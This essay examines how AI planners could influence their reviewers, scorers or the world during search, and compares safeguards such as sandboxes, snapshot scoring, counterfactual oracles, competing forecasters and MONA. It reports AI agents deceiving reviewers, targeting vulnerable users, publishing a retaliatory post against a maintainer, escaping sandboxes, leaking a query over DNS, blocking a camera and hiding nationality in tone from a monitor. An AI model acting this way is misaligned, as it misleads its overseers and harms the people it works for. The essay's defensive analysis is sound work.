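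Judging a plan by a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent the planner from influencing that person either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but will hate the life once he has it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in each:

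| Standard for judging outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Often rewards making people easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so almost any successful influence is acceptable |
| Preferences at the start | Can lock in old views or leave the person unhappy later |
| Preferences as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still reward harmful influence |
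| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Immediate preferences only, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences picked as correct | Someone must pick it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| No possible preferences of the person may favour inaction over the AI's behaviour | Often permits only inaction |

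They conclude that each standard either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and doubt that a simple solution exists. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled the question.

The venue committee faces a small version of this choice. Suppose it rates each of three venues out of ten on price and setting, with cheaper venues scoring higher on price. At first it gives price 70% of the weight and setting 30%. After seeing two drafts full of photographs, it reverses the weights.

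| Venue | Price rating | Setting rating | Score with original weights | Score with later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside hall | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| University | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Last year's venue | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Snapshot evaluation would use the original weights and pick the university. This is right if the photographs merely charmed the committee, but wrong if they reminded members of something they care about, such as how much people had disliked last year's windowless rooms. The last of the eight standards, with last year's venue as the "inaction" option, accepts both the hall and the university, because each beats last year's venue under either set of weights. This standard protects the committee from a worse venue than last year's, but still lets the planner steer the committee toward either of the other two.

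A planner can also have more reason to change its reviewers' preferences the longer it works for them. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, a system that serves the person's preferences at each moment will always bring about the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. Similarly, a planner that recommends a single venue may gain too little from changing the committee's taste to make the effort worthwhile, while one that recommends a venue every year can benefit from the new taste each time.

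A committee could also have preferences about how its views are allowed to change. It might welcome photographs but insist on revising its weights only in a full meeting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such higher-level preferences directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes using them as constraints, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

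### Why organisations restrict access to decision-makers

Employees also try to sway the people who judge their proposals. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained in 1988 why this behaviour is rational. Often only employees with a personal stake in a decision have the facts their manager needs, which gives them a reason to slant what they find out and report. The organisation makes worse decisions, and its employees spend time on persuasion that they could have spent on more productive work. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) called these losses "influence costs" and included what the organisation loses by trying to control the lobbying.

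They describe three remedies. The organisation can limit who has access to the decision-maker or takes part in the decision, change its criteria to favour people who do their productive work well, or pay people to spend their effort differently. In their analysis, an efficient organisation pays only as a last resort, after using the other two remedies.

Limiting access loses information, and the supplier example shows when the loss is worth accepting. There, the client gets a supplier worth 60 with no contact, 65 on average after an honest report and 50 after slanted references. Let q be the probability that a planner with access sends the slanted references. Open access is then worth

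65(1 − q) + 50q = 65 − 15q,

which is more than 60 only if q is below one third. A client who trusts the planner more than that should keep talking to it, and one who trusts it less should wait for the finished proposal.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, adds that organisations should limit managers' discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to the employees but little to the organisation. A choice between two nearly equal plans can be such a decision, because the client loses little by picking the wrong one, while the planner's whole score may depend on the choice. A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance, such as taking the cheaper plan, would leave the planner little to gain by lobbying.

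The comparison with employees is inexact because an employee who lobbies gives up working time, which limits how much lobbying is worthwhile. A planner can write a hundred tailored messages in little time, so most of the wasted time is the reviewer's.

### Experiments on swaying judges

No published study appears to test a planner that sways its reviewer before proposing a plan. The closest experiment, in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), begins after the reviewer has received the proposal. One AI agent sought another's approval in a data-protection review, a code review and a review of a scientific report. Each proposal contained grounds for rejection, and the reviewer had a reference document to check it against. Each agent could send up to four messages, and the reviewer had to decide by the end of the exchange.

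The researchers instructed the proposing agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. The table gives the increase in approval rate, in percentage points, over runs without such an instruction. The last column covers only runs in which the agent attempted what it was told to do and broke none of the other instructions.

| Instruction | All runs | Runs that followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
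| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Part of each increase may come from persistence alone. Ordinary runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, but an agent told to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection. The persuasion result for all runs also includes deception. The instructions forbade making things up, but 57% of persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of ordinary runs.

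The reviewers recognised threats easily. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and they never gave a threat as a reason for approving. They were much worse at questioning factual claims. In the code reviews, some agents made claims about how the software was deployed that they had no way of knowing, and the reviewer repeated those claims as fact. Smith and colleagues therefore warn that resistance to open pressure is weak evidence of resistance to deception. If the same holds before a proposal arrives, a misleading briefing is more dangerous than a threat.

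Other experiments are closer in timing but don't involve a reviewer. Smith and colleagues also paired AI researchers that shared a forum, and gave one of them a hidden aim of redirecting the other's work. As a result, the share of runs in which the second researcher changed direction rose by 21.4 percentage points. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade agents of something unrelated to their task before giving them the task. In web research, the agents then took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more sites. So an earlier conversation can change how a model does later work, but it is unknown whether it would also change how the model judges a plan.

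Limiting the number of messages may not help much. When *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) pressed nine older models to change their answers over three turns, the first turn had the largest effect.

People can be persuaded too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, then discussed it by text with an AI or a person. The AI moved their ratings by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen laypeople and 7.2 for laypeople selected through a four-round persuasion tournament. These were single conversations about political opinions, and the participants were not responsible for approving anything.

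Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated contact with AI advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust and followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

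A committee that approves a venue in March for a conference in September waits six months for feedback and never learns how the rejected venue would have worked. Its position is much like that of the participants who never saw the answers. But the experiment's questions were hard (average accuracy was 47% in a preliminary test), so a reviewer who knows the subject well may be harder to mislead.

In the experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, the researchers told the AI what to argue for or how to influence the other side, so the results show what models can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. An older experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests how training can produce such behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models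 reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random check of 20 such users could easily miss the behaviour, because it would have about a two-thirds chance of including no vulnerable ones (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). A planner trained on committee votes might similarly learn which member to approach.

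### An attack on a maintainer who rejected code

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked through his past work, searched the internet for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post contained factual errors, and the agent later apologised.

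The agent applied pressure after the verdict, so the case only approximates influence during a search. It does show an agent pressuring a gatekeeper outside of a test, apparently to get a rejection reversed. The attack didn't reverse it, and Shambaugh calls the attempt "ineffectual". It worked better on the public. In a second post, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's post instead of to his account of the events or the full discussion.

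The agent complained that he had judged its identity and not its code. But the maintainers would have rejected the code whoever wrote it, because they had set the task aside to help new programmers learn and later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes the agent's anonymous operator, who said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent told them about comments, they said, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but nobody has confirmed this. They also left the agent running for six days afterwards.

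When Shambaugh wrote his first post, the agent was still submitting code to other projects. If the maintainers of those projects had read about the attack, they were under pressure before they decided whether to accept its code.

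## Which designs remove the opportunity or the incentive?

A client can keep a planner from interfering with how its plan is judged by removing the opportunity, so that nothing the planner does before delivering the plan can affect the world, the reviewers or the scoring environment. Alternatively, the client can let the planner act but remove the incentive, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

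### Searching in a simulation

Koh and colleagues' tree search tried out actions on working web pages and had to reset the site each time it went back. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, predicts the pages instead. It relies on a world model, a model that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. Here the world model is a language model that has read enough about websites to guess what a click will do. At each page, the program works as follows:

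1. A language model suggests several possible actions and drops the ones that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, the world model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result on the scale that Koh and colleagues used, and the program averages several such ratings.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest rating, looks at the page that actually appears, and starts again.

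Gu and colleagues used 233 tasks from VisualWebArena to compare WebDreamer with tree search and with an agent that doesn't look ahead. The last two columns are averages for the shopping site.

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| Simulated search | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |
| Real tree search | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |

The difference between simulated and real search is about six tasks, which could easily be luck. The agent that used simulated search took no more actions than the agent that didn't search. Simulated search also raised the success rate on live websites, from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another set of 104. Gu and colleagues couldn't run tree search there because they had no way to reset other people's websites.

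In simulated search, the actions a planner considers and rejects don't affect the world. If it simulates ordering a supplier's last stock, it gets a text description of the predicted result, and the stock remains available.

But WebDreamer looks only one step ahead before it acts, so it doesn't produce a complete plan. When Gu and colleagues had it look two or three steps ahead, it still beat the agent without search, but by less. The model kept proposing actions that weren't available on the pages it had just predicted, so every path began to look plausible. They note that Chae and colleagues, who trained world models for particular websites at about the same time, also saw errors build up over several steps. GPT-4o is old now, and current models may well predict further ahead. Even so, moving a database takes many more steps than these shopping tasks, and some of those steps depend on how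 other people respond.

Gu and colleagues trained a smaller world model on 3.1 million interactions, which they collected with a program that clicked, typed and selected more or less at random on live websites. This moves some of the side effects from the search to the training, but it still helps, because the random clicks happen before the plan exists and so can't be chosen to favour it.

If a simulation includes the reviewers, a planner can use it to test what persuades them. The venue planner could try a hundred versions of its proposal on a simulated treasurer and submit the most persuasive one. The real treasurer would hear nothing during the search, so the planner's influence would come only through the proposal's content, but the committee would be no better off. A designer can reduce the risk by simulating the venues but not the committee.

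### Read-only tools and disposable copies

A planner often needs facts that no simulation contains, and the client can give it tools that look things up but can't change anything. This works best when the login itself is read-only, so that the database rejects any attempt to write. Read-only access protects the world and whatever part of the scoring environment the login covers, but it also prevents the planner from running experiments or placing a useful hold on a hall.

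A request for information also sends information to whoever receives it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, one of OpenAI's agents sent a question to an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 while working on a training task that involved searching for information. It sent the question through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The server that answers a DNS lookup has to receive the name, so even a seemingly harmless lookup can carry a message.

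A planner can experiment on disposable copies of a system. The database planner can run the whole migration on a copy, break it, and start again from the saved version. But the company then has to keep customer records safe in one more place, and a copy can't show how the new provider will behave on a busy day or how far a supplier will lower its price.

A copy can also mislead the reviewers if the planner's tests on it become evidence for the plan. The planner may have changed the copy, on purpose or by accident, so that its preferred migration passes. The client can prevent this by running the final plan on a copy that the planner has never touched.

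### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Scoring software is the easiest of the three targets to protect. It should run from a clean copy on a separate machine and receive the planner's proposal as data, not as code to execute. Farahbakhsh and colleagues repaired their benchmark in a similar way, and no agent corrupted the score in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment once the evaluator was locked. The main drawback is some extra running time, so there is little reason not to do it.

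A locked scorer can still receive bad inputs. Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera points at the hole, and the round ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one of the two boxes in the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole without ending the round, and then push in the first box too. Even if this takes twenty extra steps, the agent loses only 0.2 points for them and gains 1 for the second box.

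Isolating the scoring code doesn't help if the agent can change its score without touching that code. For example, a planner scored from a delivery log can change its score if it can write to the log. The client needs records the planner can't alter, such as the customers' own receipts.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI has applied several of these ideas on a very large scale. In October 2026 it stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. Searching this copy sends no requests to real websites.

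OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that three barriers surround the models during research: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet.

The July break-in showed that a single permitted network route can be enough for agents to escape. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes the shared software repository as the only route to the network that OpenAI's agents were allowed to use. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the repository and used them to escape. At Hugging Face, they used stolen credentials to search the company's internal messages for information about their own evaluation and grader.

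OpenAI then instructed its strongest models to break through the new barriers, using hundreds of billions of tokens. According to Kitson, some models escaped from their virtual machines through a series of bugs, and others passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and other shared software. It acknowledges that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses, and that complete isolation isn't feasible for now because some monitoring and testing require outside connections.

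This containment mainly protects the world from models in training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says these research settings differ from the ones in which customers use its released models. Before release, OpenAI's own staff also use new models outside the barriers, where the models can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The training barriers don't protect a company that asks a released model to plan its database migration.

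It may benefit indirectly, though. OpenAI's training had already rewarded one agent for taking over a machine. A model that trains offline can't be rewarded for taking over an outside company's server, so it has less chance to learn to do so. It can still learn to interfere with things inside the sandbox.

### Is a sandbox enough?

A good sandbox is largely enough for self-contained problems, such as laying out a circuit, because it stops the planner from influencing anything outside it. But most of the planning people want done depends on live facts that a stored copy of the web can't provide, such as whether the riverside hall is still free in September or how fast a new provider responds today.

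A sandbox also has to leave a channel open for the planner to communicate with its user. Even in a perfect sandbox, a venue planner can ask the committee how much more it would pay for a view of the river. So the sandbox can protect the world and the scoring software without preventing the planner from influencing the reviewers.

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that most plans need little outside action, and that a person can approve the rest one action at a time. Nobody seems to have measured how much outside action ordinary plans need, but Gu and colleagues' results offer some support. Their simulated search achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement of real tree search, with no extra actions on the site. The database plan might need a dozen outside actions, including requests for quotes, load tests and a trial copy of one table, and one person could approve them all in an afternoon.

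A harmful action can look sensible by itself. Placing a provisional order with supplier B to secure the stock seems prudent, and becomes a problem only if the planner then recommends supplier A. The person approving each action should therefore ask how it would affect the options the planner might reject.

That person also shouldn't judge the final plan. A treasurer who has approved eleven steps towards booking the riverside hall may find it awkward to turn the hall down. Someone outside the committee could also approve the planner's questions and put them to the members in neutral words. This is a version of the restricted access that Milgrom and Roberts describe. It can work for a committee that meets twice, but it would be far too slow for someone who talks with a planner all day.

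Step-by-step approval therefore works well when the planner needs to gather facts or run tests, but poorly when it has to talk with its reviewers. In that case, the client has to make sure the planner gains nothing by swaying them.

### Judging against the starting point

Snapshot evaluation removes the reward for interfering with any of the three targets, but someone has to save their starting state. For scoring software, this means keeping copies of the code, settings and data. This is almost as easy for a reviewer that is a language model, because the client can open a new session with the same model and instructions and leave out everything the planner has sent.

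People can't be reset, but a committee can write down its criteria and their weights before the planner starts, and keep one member out of contact until the proposal arrives. If members later realise they forgot wheelchair access, they can add it at a meeting without the planner's drafts in front of them, then rescore every venue.

As the supplier example showed, a strict snapshot discards what the planner has learned. The client can recover much of it by having someone else repeat the planner's lookups and give the results to the isolated reviewer. This works for supplier B's delivery record, because anyone who queries it will get the same answer. If the planner selected which references to collect, repeating its search exactly would reproduce that selection, so the second person has to ask for all the references.

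Snapshots are also less reliable when a planner works for the same client repeatedly, because the snapshot for this year's conference already includes any change the planner made to the committee's habits last year. Keeping the oldest criteria and comparing them with the current ones would at least show how much they have changed.

### Answers that count only when nobody reads them

Hudson traces the concern about AI systems whose predictions affect outcomes to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, which proposed the counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks this AI a question, its answer is either sealed or released at random. Nobody sees a sealed answer until the outcome is known, and the answer is then scored against that outcome. People can read and use a released answer, but the AI gets no score for it. The AI doesn't know whether its answer will be sealed, so its best answer is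 always an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

A counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so in the bank-run example it would gain nothing from a forecast that made a run almost certain. The design protects both the world and the reviewers from influence through the answer.

However, if the draw seals one answer in a hundred, the AI gets only one score per hundred questions, and the client has to manage without each sealed answer. The forecast also describes what would happen if it were not published, so it may be wrong once the newspaper prints it.

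A more serious limit for planning is that no one carries out a sealed plan, so it can't be scored on how well it works. A counterfactual oracle can forecast what the university will charge next September, which would help a planner, but it can't learn to recommend venues from how well its recommendations turn out.

Sealing the answer also doesn't stop a counterfactual oracle from sabotaging events before it answers. For example, it could cancel the engineer's login so that a late migration is easy to forecast. The oracle therefore needs a sandbox as well.

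### Advisers that gain nothing by steering

Hudson removes the incentive to steer the client's choice by making advisers compete. One of Hudson's examples is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, at which the hospital withholds the extra care and nine in ten of these patients die.

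The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but the forecaster could then lie about the option it wants the hospital to reject. Under the logarithmic score, honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected score is −0.50. If the forecaster says 90% without care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score rises to −0.33. The hospital doesn't discover that the 95% was false, because it never gives the care.

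Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with a single forecaster, if the client always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one

its own score − the average score of the others.

For each option, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters tell the same lie, so each gets 0. If one switches to an honest forecast of 20% for extra care, the hospital gives extra care. The honest forecaster's ordinary score is then −0.50 and the liar's is −2.41, so the honest forecaster gains the difference, 1.91, and the liar loses it. A forecaster also gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easily predicted option, because that raises both ordinary scores equally.

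Hudson proved that the client picks the truly best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees this. The competition also doesn't require the client to put a value on each outcome in advance, as the shares proposed by Oesterheld and Conitzer do.

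The client can also search a long list of options quickly by asking for forecasts about each half, keeping the better half and repeating. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options. The options have to be detailed, though, because if a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still steer the choice of meal.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded forecasts for their effect on the client's choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the action the client chose but less accurate about the other actions, and the client's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and the client's results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster and to a greater extent than removing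 the reward for steering, at least when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson names unequal information as an open problem. A planner that can act during its search could deliberately create unequal information. Suppose supplier A has a 70% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has an 80% chance. The planner secretly uses up most of B's stock, which cuts B's chance to 5%. The planner then forecasts 5% for B, while its rival still forecasts 80%. The client believes the more favourable forecast and picks B, so the delivery has a 95% chance of being late. The planner's ordinary score is −0.20 and the rival's is −1.54, so the planner gains 1.34.

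So competition can protect a client from slanted forecasts but also reward secret sabotage. If the rival has a full record of what the planner has done, it also forecasts 5% and the gain disappears.

### Leaving one path out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. The designer draws a causal influence diagram and marks the things the agent shouldn't use as a means to its reward, such as a reviewer's opinions. The agent then trains on the score it would have received if it had affected those things only as some harmless default action would.

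In the notation of the supplier example, let e(∅) be the state the evaluator would be in if the planner had done nothing during its search. Marking the evaluator changes the score to

V(p; w(s), e(∅)).

Sending slanted references and proposing A now scores −10 instead of 25. Using up B's stock still scores 30 because it changes the world itself, so the designer has to mark B's stock as well. A discount from B still counts because the price is unmarked.

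The main advantage over a full snapshot is being able to choose what to exclude. The method also handles unrelated changes better. If the treasurer changes their mind after talking to a colleague, a snapshot doesn't reflect the change, but e(∅) does because the change would have happened anyway.

To use a path-specific objective, someone has to work out what the reviewer would have thought without the planner. In a simulation, the designer can run the default action and observe the result. For a real committee, this takes a good causal model of the members, which nobody has. The designer also has to identify everything worth marking before training starts. The objective removes the agent's reason to influence the treasurer, but gives it no reason to avoid doing so. If sending the treasurer forty messages is useful for some other purpose, the objective won't stop the agent from sending them.

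### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, needs no causal model of the reviewer. It is the step-by-step training that Farquhar and colleagues used in their test-writing experiment. The reward for each step is

r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is any immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, but the approval isn't, because the overseer is thinking ahead.

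Under this method, the venue planner earns credit for placing holds on the university only if the overseer thinks the holds are a good idea. Even if the overseer doesn't notice what the holds are for and gives them an average rating, the planner earns no credit for them from the later approval of the riverside hall.

In a second experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model had to approve or reject loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised the model if its rewritten text discussed nationality.

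Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model was encoding nationality in its tone. It called a Welsh applicant's debt ratio "very low", but described the same finances as needing careful consideration when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and the same change made no difference to its performance.

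This closely resembles a planner that prepares its reviewer, because the wording at the first step influences the judgement at the second. Here, though, the same model handled both steps.

In Camera Dropbox, the agent trained with MONA left the camera alone, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block it. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task, but there was still a range of planning horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

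The overseer has to judge each step without looking at its results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the result of a fixed model's decision, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. A developer might similarly rate search steps by how often the committee later approves the plan, which would restore the credit MONA removes.

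MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly. Because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better detection instead. They gave this advice in January 2025, eighteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

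The method doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A model could still special-case the tests in the test-writing task, and a planner could still mislead the overseer about a step. A harness that submits the highest-scoring of several attempts can also undo the benefit, because it selects for early steps that raised the final score, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

### Scoring the plan twice

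A client who can't redesign the planner can still have its plan scored twice, once against the situation before the search and once against the situation after. Someone has to save the records, the criteria and the list of options before the planner starts. When the proposal arrives, a person who has had no contact with the planner scores both it and the best rejected option against each situation. If that person scored only the proposal, the client might miss any damage the planner had done to the rejected option.

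Suppose the supplier planner both used up B's stock and sent the slanted references, then proposed A. Scoring each combination separately shows how much each action contributed:

| | Reviewer before contact | Reviewer after contact |
|---|---|---|
| World before the search | −10 | 25 |
| World after the search | 30 | 65 |

A's score has risen by 75 points, of which 40 come from the change in the world and 35 from the change in the reviewer. (The two parts add up exactly because this score is a simple difference. With other scores they may not.)

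Someone then has to determine how much of each part came from information and how much from influence. The 40 points from the change in the world are influence, because the date on the order shows that B still had stock when the search began. To divide the 35 points from the change in the reviewer, a second person can collect all of A's references instead of the planner's selection. If the reviewer's estimate of A then falls from 85 to 60, 10 of the 35 points came from information and 25 from the planner's selection.

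An honest query passes this test. If B's delivery record is good, B's score rises from 10 to 30, and anyone who repeats the query can confirm why. A discount that the planner negotiated would count as influence, but the client would welcome it, so finding influence is a reason to ask questions rather than reject the plan.

The check can miss changes that the snapshot doesn't capture. For example, a phone call to the manager of the riverside hall may leave no record to compare. Scores also vary by chance, particularly when the reviewer is a language model, so the client should score the same plan several times in each condition. If scores within a condition differ by five points, a four-point gap between conditions needs no explanation, but the client shouldn't sign the contract until someone can explain a gap of 75 points.
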